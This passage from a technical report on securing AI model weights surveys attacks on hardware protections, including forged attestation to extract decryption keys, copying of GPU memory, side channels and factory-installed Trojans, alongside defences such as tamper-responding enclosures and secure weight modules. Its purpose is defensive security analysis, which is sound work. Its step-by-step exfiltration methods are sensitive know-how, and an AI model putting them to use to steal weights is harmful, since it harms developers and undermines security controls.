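To steal the example model, an attacker would first need the encrypted terabyte, which they might have because they run the cloud storage that holds it. They would then write a false report that an approved loader is running on a genuine Intel server, and include their own public key in it. The broker would find a valid signature and an approved fingerprint, encrypt the model's 32-byte key with that public key and send it. The attacker could then decrypt the model on an ordinary computer and keep it.

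If the broker accepts any genuine, up-to-date machine, an attacker needs only one such machine on a workbench. Guards at the developer's data center would then make no difference, because the attack doesn't involve the server that runs the model.

The same forgery defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation. In NVIDIA's design, software in the confidential VM passes on the GPU's signed report, which shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode but not which GPU is doing the work. For that, the broker has to trust the software in the VM, and it trusts that software because of the CPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's attestation and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They tried this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE. They did not extract a key from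 an NVIDIA chip, so the result is little evidence of how well NVIDIA's own root of trust would resist attack.

Better protection for Intel's attestation program would not have been enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from the enclave of Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from an interposer. A VM that holds a model's decryption key could be similarly vulnerable, depending on how its software uses the key.

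### A root secret extracted by software

Some attackers may not need to open the case. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. Their attacker has full control of the host and can rewrite the server's firmware, which is possible through its remote-management controller.

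AMD had designed its attestation keys to survive bugs in the firmware. Each chip contains a root seed, and its start-up code puts the seed through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Each hash takes the seed down one firmware version:

seed(*v* − 1) = *H*(seed(*v*))

The chip gives its firmware only the seed for the version it is running. Old firmware can't compute the seed for a newer version, because that would require reversing *H*. So once AMD fixes a bug, updated chips sign with keys that the faulty firmware never had. But anyone who has the root seed can calculate all of these keys.

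Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without publishing details. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's security-critical fuses, which store permanent data, against reading but not properly against writing. This let them recover the root seed in two independent ways. They could then use the seed to forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw they had exploited.

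The researchers reported the two stages of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026. They demonstrated it only on Milan processors, which a key broker can refuse. Still, the attack means a company can't assume that stealing attestation keys requires soldering.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Active interposer, under €50 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX memory | Out of scope; a mode on newer Intel chips helps |
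| WireTap (2025) | Passive interposer | Servers with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive interposer, under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| BadFuse (2026) | Software control of the server | AMD EPYC Milan | Root seed for attestation | AMD published a security brief on the first stage |

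### When "out of scope" is a good enough answer

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop attackers with physical access, as it had stated in a 2021 publication. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives the same answer for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a mitigation. NVIDIA's architects also exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the scope of their protections, as the previous section described.

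A quick fix is unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing CPUs by updating their microcode (the low-level instructions built into a processor). Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer an integrity mode that gives extra protection against pointing two addresses at one memory location, as Battering RAM does. Intel does not claim that this mode stops an interposer that only observes memory traffic.

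The vendors' answer is reasonable if the developer trusts whoever physically controls the servers and the key broker releases keys only to those servers. Large cloud companies may well satisfy the first condition. Ordinary attestation doesn't help with the second, because it identifies the type of chip and the software but not who has the machine.

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, is meant to fill this gap. The company that runs the data center reads each CPU's unique ID and signs a certificate for it. The broker checks the attestation as usual, then confirms that the CPU's ID matches one of these certificates. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can still forge a report, but the CPU maker's certificate ties that key to the home server's ID, which the data center company never certified. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

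Intel and AMD offer narrower versions of such checks. Intel supports ownership certificates for its own CPUs, and AMD can give registered cloud companies a special signing key. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed their attack, TEE users began moving towards checks of this kind, including lists of individually approved CPUs.

These checks fail if the stolen key comes from a machine on the list. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the company's servers, and makes the company responsible for guarding those servers. A technician with a few minutes alone with a listed server could therefore steal its key and use it to pass the check from anywhere. On Milan, an intruder using Shen and Qin's method should be able to do the same without entering the building. Someone might also extract a key before the server is delivered, so Sakurai suggests that the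 buyer reset the server's attestation data when installing it.

In some deployments, the first condition also fails from the outset. In the case Pogorelec describes, the customer insists on using its own data center, so the list of approved machines would consist of machines owned by the party from whom the developer wants to keep the weights. The condition also fails against leading states, which can recruit or place insiders at a trusted cloud company. Thiergart and colleagues list the exclusion of physical attacks as one of the gaps between commercial accelerators and SL5. Closing that gap would require an enclosure that destroys its secrets when someone opens it.

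### Readable weights in GPU memory

The attacks so far target the CPU's keys, but the weights are mostly held in GPU memory, which Hopper and Blackwell isolate without encrypting. *CloakLM*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, tests what a thief could do with a raw copy of that memory and how much protection scrambling the layout would add.

The researchers adapted an earlier attack called TunnelS, which uses a modified driver to copy GPU memory over PCIe, the standard link between a server's CPU and its GPUs, while the link is idle. The copy contains all the bytes but no record of where each layer is. On an unprotected server this is only a small obstacle, because the serving software puts weights in long unbroken stretches of memory. The researchers tried different orders for the stretches until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a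 model, equal to 16 layers of Llama.

CloakLM's defence shuffles the order in which layers load and scatters each layer around memory in pages of 2 megabytes (MB). The GPU already translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations, so the model runs as before. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the share of memory laid out in unbroken stretches fell from 91 percent to about 2 percent. The same attack then failed to rebuild even 64 MB in the time allowed. The 32 pages in 64 MB can be ordered in 32! ways, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

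CloakLM also fills the idle PCIe link with dummy traffic, which increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. That delay might give an alarm time to go off, but it would not stop an attacker who has hours of access.

The defence adds little delay. The researchers measured no slowdown in producing tokens, and none overall as long as the system reshuffled memory only about once every 1,500 steps. Scattering the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds. The dummy traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 35 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 20 minutes longer to load, or less if several GPUs loaded their shares in parallel.

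It is harder to judge how much protection this provides. The enormous number of orderings protects only against a thief who tries them blindly. Every page still contains readable weights, so a thief could instead look for statistical patterns that link pages from the same layer, or compare the pages with a published model from the same family. The thief can also keep the copy and work on it for years. The researchers want reconstruction to cost more than training an equivalent model, and an eight-hour test can't establish that it does.

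The experimental setup also differed from a leading company's servers. The experiments ran models of at most 30 billion weights on NVIDIA's L40S, a cheaper data-center card with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers can be trusted, so it offers no protection against a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, the main attacker that confidential computing is meant to stop.

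The researchers present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing, and the two cover different attacks. Confidential mode should block an attack like TunnelS, because the GPU rejects requests from outside the protected VM. It should also defeat Hermes, an attack that rebuilds a model by recording PCIe traffic, because NVIDIA encrypts that link. The researchers only emulated Hermes, on a small image classifier, where shuffling cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than chance. Confidential mode does not protect against someone who probes the HBM itself, inside the accelerator's package. CloakLM's scrambling might slow such an attack, but the experiments did not include one.

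### Weights from a chip's emissions

Even if HBM were encrypted, the chip's arithmetic units would have to work on unencrypted weights. As they calculate, the chip unintentionally leaks information through its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, which is called a side channel. Multiplying by different weights produces slightly different signals. An attacker who knows the inputs can try several guesses for a weight, predict how the signal would vary between inputs for each guess, and keep the one that best fits the measurements.

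BarraCUDA, an attack by Horvath and colleagues, recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for products such as robots and cameras. The models were convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. This is a serious problem for companies that sell devices with a model inside, because any buyer can examine the chip in a laboratory.

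Many other side channels reveal only a model's architecture. *CloakLM* reviews attacks that measure delays on links shared with the victim, and finds that they reveal only coarse properties such as the model's size or architecture. It also cites DeepTheft, a 2024 attack that infers architecture from power use. Knowing the architecture would help a thief who already has the weights, but without them the thief would still have to pay to train the model.

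Data-center GPUs are much harder to attack than a Jetson board. A server's accelerators process many users' requests in one batch, with thousands of arithmetic units working at the same time, so the signal from any one multiplication is hard to separate from the rest. The attacker also may not know the other users' inputs. The number of weights is another obstacle, since recovering a trillion at one per second would take nearly 32,000 years. A real attack could use one recording for many weights, so that figure doesn't guarantee safety, but neither BarraCUDA nor any attack that *CloakLM* reviews comes close to recovering a leading model's weights from a data center.

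A side channel can also defeat these protections by leaking the decryption key or the chip's signing key instead of the weights. Designers can hide these keys by masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation. Masking a 32-byte key adds far less computation than masking every multiplication in the model, so keys may be both more tempting to attackers and better protected than the weights.

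### Circuits added at the factory

With a hardware Trojan, the attacker doesn't have to measure anything. In the covert-channel attack by Barbaza and colleagues, the chip's designer or manufacturer adds a circuit that reads weights from the chip's memory and hides them in its Wi-Fi transmissions. Every Wi-Fi frame (a packet of data) begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The Trojan makes parts of this pattern very slightly weaker to represent ones and leaves them unchanged for zeros. The intended receiver does not detect the change, but an attacker within range can collect one byte of the model from each frame.

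The Trojan increased the amount of logic in use on the researchers' programmable chip by about 1 percent. Noise corrupts some of the stolen bits, but the Trojan sends the weights in a loop, so the attacker can record them several times and take a majority vote on each bit. Over a stable, fast connection, the largest of the four models leaked within two hours.

These were small models for image and gesture recognition. The prototype chip had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers fed in the weights from outside. The experiment therefore shows that the radio channel works, but it did not test a connection from an accelerator's memory to the transmitter. The researchers argue that the chip's manufacturer could easily add one.

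The method does not scale to large models. For *N* weights of *p* bits each, with *B* bytes hidden in each frame, the number of frames needed is

*F* = *N p* / (8 *B*)

At one byte per frame, a single pass over a trillion 8-bit weights would require 10¹² frames. This would take more than three years even at 10,000 frames a second.

By the same formula, a Trojan that could read the 32-byte decryption key would need only 32 frames, or a few hundred with repetition. Attestation would give no warning, because the chip would still report genuine hardware and approved software.

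## Can an accelerator be sealed so that opening it destroys its secrets?

Hardware security modules (HSMs), which banks have relied on for decades, destroy their keys when someone opens them. HSMs are small, run cool and protect a few kilobytes of keys, whereas an accelerator gives off around a kilowatt of heat and can hold more than 100 GB of weights. Nobody has yet shown publicly that the same protection works for an accelerator.

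### How an HSM protects its keys

In a typical high-security HSM, the manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a flexible sheet covered with fine conductive tracks, sets it in hard resin and puts it in a metal case. The tracks run back and forth so close together that a drill would probably cut one or push two into contact. A circuit inside monitors this mesh continuously. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes measuring either the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much electric charge it holds at a given voltage), both of which change when the mesh is damaged.

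Other sensors cover ways around the mesh:

- A temperature sensor detects freezing. Very cold memory keeps its contents for a while after the power goes off, which would give an attacker time to read it.
- A voltage sensor detects glitches, the brief dips or spikes that can make a processor skip a security check.
- A light sensor detects that someone has opened the case or is aiming a laser at the chip.
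- A radiation sensor detects X-rays, which can show the layout inside or disturb the memory.

The module keeps a master key in memory that loses its contents without power. A battery powers this memory and the sensors when the module is unplugged. The module's other keys can be kept in ordinary storage, encrypted with the master key. If a sensor detects tampering, the module zeroizes (erases) the master key by cutting power to the memory or overwriting it. This takes almost no time, because the master key is only a few dozen bytes long, and it makes all the other keys unreadable. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) outlines a design in which loss of battery power also triggers the tamper response, so waiting for the battery to run out doesn't help an attacker.

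### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US standards agency NIST sets security requirements for cryptographic devices in a standard called FIPS 140-3. Accredited laboratories test each device, which then receives a level from 1 to 4. The physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | What the device must have | What happens when someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality parts with ordinary protective coatings | Nothing |
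| 2 | An opaque casing or coating, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any covers | The damage is visible afterwards |
| 3 | A casing or coating so hard that breaking through would probably wreck the device; vents that block probes; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests showing that they do no harm | Opening a cover or door erases the keys |
| 4 | A detection layer around the whole device, plus active protection against abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and deliberately induced faults | Penetration from any direction erases the keys |

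Only Level 4 requires the device to detect a hole drilled through any side. At Level 3, an attacker who drills without breaking anything might not set off an alarm.

### How certified devices have been broken

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating on sale in 2025, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any. The devices include a whole server, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes as the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4, under the older standard FIPS 140-2. Neither manufacturer publishes much about its defences, so outsiders must judge them mainly by the lack of known breaks.

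In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, an older device with the top rating under the original FIPS 140 standard, without opening it. The device's banking software would export its keys encrypted with another key, and they arranged for that other key to be weak enough to find by trial and error. They needed about 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permissions, and two days of searching on a circuit board that cost about $1,000.

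In 2008 another Cambridge group, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, attacked two certified models of card-payment terminal. The terminals erased their keys if someone opened them. But the connection to the customer's card was outside the protected area and carried the card details and PIN unencrypted. On one model the researchers could reach this connection with a paperclip without triggering the terminal's tamper detection.

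Neither attack had to beat the tamper sensors. But in 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American hardware hacker, got past a protective mesh on an Infineon chip that many computers used to store encryption keys. The work took him about six months. He dissolved the chip's casing with acid and tapped its internal connections with tiny needles.

A leading state could spend far more. Petrie and Aarne think such attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they found the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a lot if an attacker has to open thousands of chips, for instance to get around a limit on how a country uses them. It matters less to a weight thief, who may need to open only one enclosure. Even if that cost $10 million, it would be 1 percent of the budget RAND assigns to its strongest class of attacker.

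### Showing a break-in or responding to it

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls hardware tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has attacked it. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to an attack immediately, for example by deleting its keys.

Tamper evidence is easier to build, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says it may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. For example, a cloud company that rents servers to an AI developer could lose the contract and its reputation if an inspector found a broken seal, so it has a strong reason to leave the seals alone. Someone who has stolen a server has no contract to lose, will never let an inspector see it, and has plenty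 of time to work on the enclosure. A talk abstract from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) notes that tamper-evident enclosures and similar defences are limited when attackers have unlimited time with the hardware.

Cheap enclosures may work well in a guarded building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines them with sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates, from three weeks of research, that the materials would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computers they protect. The aim was to let rivals check how each other's data centers are used, not to stop a single theft by a determined attacker.

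Tamper evidence is less useful for protecting weights than for enforcing a treaty, because the weights may already have been stolen by the time an inspector finds a broken seal. Inspections help more before the weights arrive, when they can uncover a memory interposer or other device that an attacker has already fitted. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the operator can investigate as soon as the signal stops. The operator might still arrive too late to prevent a theft.

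### Enclosures that generate their own key

A battery-powered alarm has an obvious weak point, since the keys exist the whole time and survive if the attacker manages to disable the alarm. An alternative is to store no key at all and derive it from the enclosure whenever the device starts. The enclosure then works as a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a device-specific key from random manufacturing variation. O'Gara and colleagues describe this approach, citing a 2018 design by Immler and others. (Vincent Immler is also one of O'Gara's co-authors.)

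No two meshes come off the production line exactly alike. At the factory, the device measures the electrical properties of its own mesh and turns them into a string of bits, *r*. Measurements are never quite the same twice, so the device needs a way to correct small differences. A common method is to pick a random key *k*, use an error-correcting code to expand it into a longer string *C*(*k*), and store only

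*h* = *r* ⊕ *C*(*k*)

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of one string is flipped wherever the other has a 1. The device then deletes *r* and *k*. At the next start it measures the mesh again, gets a slightly different string *r*′, and computes

*h* ⊕ *r*′ = *C*(*k*) ⊕ (*r* ⊕ *r*′)

The result is *C*(*k*) with an error wherever the two measurements differ. If there are at most *t* errors, the code removes them and the device recovers *k*. Drilling a hole changes more than *t* bits, so nobody can recover *k*, including the device. Reading *h* doesn't help the attacker, who would also need the measurement of the undamaged mesh.

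Once the device has the key, the sensing circuit switches to monitoring for tampering. If it detects any, it deletes the key and everything decrypted with it. The key doesn't exist anywhere while the power is off, so the device needs no battery in storage or transit.

Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks, so a running device also needs an active alarm. They add that an attacker might read the key with a microscopic probe or a laser while the chip is using it. The designer therefore has to lay out the circuits so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

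Their other objection is that if the derived key unlocks only the chip's firmware, a single leaked copy of that firmware could make every disabled stolen chip work again. This is less of a problem for protecting weights, because the derived key could instead unlock a signing key that is different in every chip and that no employee has seen.

Choosing *t* would be harder for an accelerator than for a small device, because accelerators heat up and cool down as their workload changes, which alters the measurements. A high *t* tolerates those changes but might also tolerate a very small hole.

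### Getting a kilowatt out

The resin and plastic that protect an HSM would cook an accelerator. Heat flows through a wall only if the inside is hotter than the outside, and the temperature difference is

Δ*T* = *P L* / (*k A*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *L* the thickness of the wall, *A* its area and *k* how well the material conducts heat. Petrie and colleagues applied this to a chip that gives off 700 watts over 820 square millimetres, behind 2 centimetres of copper. The difference is a little over 42 °C, so with the outside at 20 °C the chip would run at about 62 °C, which is acceptable. At 1,200 watts, the figure Petrie and Aarne give for NVIDIA's B200, the difference through the same area would be 73 °C. The B200 spreads its heat over two large pieces of silicon, which would roughly halve that.

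Copper conducts heat about 2,000 times as well as ordinary plastic or resin. By the same formula, a plastic layer only a tenth of a millimetre thick would need a temperature difference of more than 400 °C across it to carry 700 watts. A conventional mesh therefore can't go between the chip and its cooler. Either the protective layer between them has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well, or the enclosure has to surround the cooler too.

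If the enclosure surrounds the cooler, something has to carry the heat out. Eight B200s give off 9.6 kilowatts of heat. Water that warms by 10 °C has to flow at about 14 litres a minute to remove it, which requires a pipe roughly a centimetre wide. The opening for that pipe would be much larger than the hole an attacker would need to drill. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat through a solid wall to a second loop outside.

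For air cooling, they suggest walls of metal-coated foam that let air through but leave no straight path for a tool. A radio inside would sense the exact shape of the foam and detect any change. The prototype tests they cite used only metal probes, so it is unclear whether the radio would detect a plastic or glass one.

### Links through the wall

Every cable that passes through the enclosure needs a gap in the mesh, and an attacker can tap it outside. The data on it therefore has to be encrypted, and how much data that is depends on where the wall goes. Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost for an H100, assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

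| Traffic to encrypt | Speed | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the server and outside network (PCIe) | 128 GB per second | About 0.5% |
| To other GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB per second | About 3% |
| To the chip's own memory (HBM) | 3,000 GB per second | About 11% |

These are rough figures for encryption using general arithmetic. Dedicated circuits can do it more efficiently, and Blackwell already has them for NVLink. An enclosure around an eight-GPU server would need to encrypt only the traffic that leaves the server, while single-chip enclosures would also need to encrypt NVLink traffic.

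Encrypting the links does not control what the chip sends over them. An intruder who takes over the software can still request the weights from the chip without touching the enclosure, so the circuits inside also have to block such requests.

### Repairs and false alarms

Accelerators fail often, and a sealed enclosure makes them harder to replace. If each one has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, an enclosure around eight has a 34 percent chance of at least one failure that year, and an enclosure around a 72-GPU rack has a 98 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay shut after a few failures. Spares are easier to use in a rack where every GPU connects through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

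Smaller enclosures limit the loss from a failure and the damage from a break-in. If each of the eight accelerators has its own enclosure, an attacker who opens one finds only an eighth of the example model in memory. But the attacker might also find that chip's signing key and use it to get the model's decryption key from the key broker.

A bank with a handful of HSMs can tolerate false alarms, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 100,000 accelerators gave one false alarm a century, the operator would have 1,000 a year, nearly three a day. A training run that used all the chips together would have to stop or work around the missing chip each time.

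The damage from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. In some proposals, it permanently destroys the chip so that nobody can use it after breaking its controls. But erasing the secrets is enough to stop weight theft. The developer has another stored copy of the weights, so a false alarm causes a delay but no loss of data. Someone must then inspect the accelerator and give it a new signing key, and an attacker could target that procedure too.

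An attacker might also trigger the tamper response on purpose. If a network command could do this, an intruder could disable a whole data center at once. To prevent this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes self-contained detection and response circuits that cannot be triggered remotely.

### Erasing a terabyte in time

When the example model runs on eight accelerators, each holds 125 GB of weights. At the H100's memory speed of about 3 TB per second, overwriting them would take about 42 milliseconds. According to Petrie and Aarne, active sensing can respond in something closer to a millisecond, but in that time the accelerator could overwrite only about 2 percent of its weights. The accelerator would also have to keep working normally throughout the erasure, so an attacker could prevent it by first cutting the accelerator's power or crashing it.

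Cutting the power also erases the memory, but not instantly. In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues cooled ordinary computer memory to −50 °C and found that it had lost less than 1 percent of its bits after ten minutes without power. HBM is harder to reach than the removable modules they used, but an enclosure that relies on power loss to erase the weights still has to detect cooling early and keep the attacker out until the weights are erased.

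The delay would almost disappear if the weights in HBM were encrypted and the key existed only on the processor. Erasing that 32-byte key would make all 125 GB unreadable. The processor would still hold some readable data in its own memory, usually tens of megabytes, but it could overwrite that in a tiny fraction of a second. Hopper and Blackwell, however, keep the weights unencrypted in HBM. If an alarm on one of these chips erased only the keys, the thief could no longer decrypt the file on the drive or pass attestation, but the whole model would still be readable in HBM.

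Because such data can be read, the tamper protection in the draft SL5 standard must cover the compute cores and accelerator memory, not just the root of trust. Thiergart and colleagues also want chip makers to protect against tampering during design and manufacturing. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organization's risk assessment and lists zeroization only as a possible response. It specifies FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, but sets no FIPS level for accelerators. A company could therefore claim to meet the tamper-protection requirement with anything from a seal to a full detection mesh, unless a later version is more specific.

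### The FlexHEG enclosure and its prototypes

The most detailed public proposal for sealing an accelerator is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie and Aarne developed it in a series of reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. FlexHEG's main purpose is to enforce agreed rules on how people use AI chips, but its enclosure would also protect weights.

The enclosure contains one or more AI chips, all their memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that checks what they do. Breaking in triggers the erasure of secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the private key used for signing. The designers can also make the break-in destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways of doing this:

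- Capacitors inside the enclosure send a surge of voltage through the chip. This would be fairly easy to add to existing accelerators.
- Thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches, called antifuses, permanently change the chip's circuits. The manufacturer has to build these in from the start.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, destroys the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

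The 2025 roadmap gives priority to a less ambitious design, a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work to adapt existing methods. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper resistance lower priority because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights.

There is little sign that companies have sealed accelerators this way. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described plans for a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early prototype worked in a demonstration that November, and FlexHEG projects received about $4 million. But by early 2026, no FlexHEG projects were active, which the article attributes to high costs and weak commercial incentives.

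It also names two start-ups working on the problem. Earendil is developing hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. TamperSec makes enclosures for existing servers. According to a recruitment post by jonathan h, these prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. Neither source gives test results, so it is hard to know how well these products would resist a skilled attacker.

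### Eighteen months to four years

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security, including protection against tampering, with 18 months to four years of committed work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites a longer estimate from the same report, four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips. Both estimates assume that the chip companies lead the work, which the article notes they haven't yet done for tamper protection.

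Public money might help start this work. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million. It would produce a mature prototype, including an anti-tamper enclosure, for industry to turn into a product. That is little compared with the cost of training leading models, but the experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof module for weights only eighth in importance.

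Petrie and Aarne expected a further delay before protected chips replaced the ones already in use. They estimated a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on building the protection into its chips. Rules that apply to everyone's chips would have to wait that long. A developer that only wants to protect its own weights could do so much sooner, once it had enough sealed servers to run the model and stopped loading the weights onto any others.

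## Could a chip run a model but be unable to output its weights?

A sealed enclosure can protect an accelerator from physical tampering, but an intruder who controls the server's software can still instruct the accelerator to copy out its weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, researchers at RAND, Irregular and several other organizations propose a secure weight module that would have no way to carry out that instruction. The module would store the weights and run the model inside a single tamper-resistant boundary, and would do little besides accept questions and return answers.

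The idea comes from the HSM, but a secure weight module would have to contain something close to a full GPU rather than an HSM's fairly simple circuits.

### One request through the module

The proposed chip divides its memory into a weight store, which accepts data only once, and a working area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways connect the two, and the chip has only the few instructions it needs to run a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. A separate circuit, the integrity monitor, checks that the chip performs only valid operations.

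Writing the weights only once helps keep them secret. An attacker who could overwrite part of the store could keep the layer they wanted to steal and replace every later layer with one that passes its input along unchanged. The module's final output would then be the target layer's output, and the attacker could work out that layer's weights from a series of chosen inputs.

The proposal is only an outline, but a module built to it would handle a request roughly like this:

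1. The server sends the user's text as a list of token numbers. The interface has no field for a memory address, so an attacker can't direct the module to the weight store.
2. The module looks up each token in a table and writes the matching row of numbers into the working area. These numbers are themselves weights, but at this stage they can go only to the first layer.
3. The arithmetic units receive weights from the store and intermediate values from the working area. They send only their results back to the working area. Each part of the chip uses the shared connections in fixed time slots, so that delays don't reveal anything about the weights.
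4. The control circuits start the next layer. Hardware enforces the order of operations, and a cryptographic tag on each memory address exposes any change to it. An attacker therefore can't run one layer and then copy out the result, which is how the composition attack described earlier works.
5. Throughout, the integrity monitor watches for invalid operations. If someone disturbs the power supply to make the chip skip a step, the monitor raises a fault, and the module can stop before it outputs anything.
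6. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The module chooses the next token itself and outputs only that token's number.

The last step greatly reduces how much information leaves the module. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token's ID number takes up about 2 bytes, while the full list of scores, at 2 bytes each, would take up 200,000 bytes.

The table lookup in step 2 copies weights into the working area on every request, so the proposal's claim that the fixed pathways would prevent any weight data from leaking there can't be literally true. The protection comes from letting data leave the working area only at the end of the model. An attacker could still train an imitation on the module's answers, which the researchers call an open problem.

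### Less to attack and less to prove

An attack surface is everything an attacker could try to exploit. In the confidential GPU systems described earlier, it includes the operating system in the virtual machine, the GPU driver, the firmware and the program that loads the weights. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced TEE deployments have dozens of such components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

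A secure weight module would contain no operating system, hypervisor or driver, so bugs in that software could not expose the weights. A server outside the module would still use such software to receive requests and pass them on. An intruder who took over the server could use the model, and might be able to read users' conversations, but would have no command for reading out the weights. The attack surface would shrink to the interface, the circuits that load and decrypt the weights, and the update mechanism.

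A simpler device might also be easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that a design has some property for every possible input, not just the inputs that somebody tests. The researchers think formal verification is probably impractical for ordinary processors, which have billions of transistors and complicated internal designs, but more plausible for an inference chip with a small set of instructions.

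Proving that a GPU can't output a model's weights is difficult more because it runs programs than because it has billions of transistors. One kilobyte of program memory can hold any of 2⁸¹⁹² programs, and the proof would have to cover every one an attacker might load. On a chip with a fixed sequence of operations, weights always take the same route, whatever their values. Such a chip would also need billions of transistors to run large models, but most would belong to identical memory cells and multipliers, and a proof about one multiplier applies to all the copies.

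It is less obvious what to prove, because any working model's output depends on its weights. A realistic aim is to show that no series of requests can make a weight reach the output except through the model's complete calculation. How much that calculation reveals is a separate problem. HSM designers can rely on decades of cryptographic research into which operations are safe to offer, but no comparable research exists for AI models.

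A proof would also cover only the design. It could not rule out a circuit added at the factory, and it would cover electromagnetic emissions only if the mathematical description of the chip included them.

### Targets and status

The researchers suggest that a module should reduce performance by less than 10 percent. They expect the inference chip's design to be the main limit on speed, with the security features having a smaller effect. They think the full module is probably several years from production.

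The experts ranked it eighth in importance, just above formal verification of security properties. It did not make the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which also took into account each project's difficulty and how much others were already doing.

### Inference chips that also run Doom

Companies already sell or plan chips designed for inference (running a trained model rather than training one), but these chips may be able to do other things too. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a chip that OpenAI designed from scratch to run language models. OpenAI's engineers also showed it running a fluid simulation and the 1993 video game Doom, the latter at 36 frames per second. A chip that can run such different programs can also run one that copies weights, unless something else prevents it.

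Jalapeño also shows why chip designers want to keep that flexibility. When OpenAI first tested DeepSeek's models on the chip, it had no code for one of their main calculations, so its coding agent wrote some. In some settings, the chip's throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks, with no change to the hardware. The designers of a secure weight module would have to choose its operations before manufacture and could not make improvements like these afterwards. Over a chip's lifetime, the performance lost as a result could exceed the 10 percent the researchers are prepared to accept.

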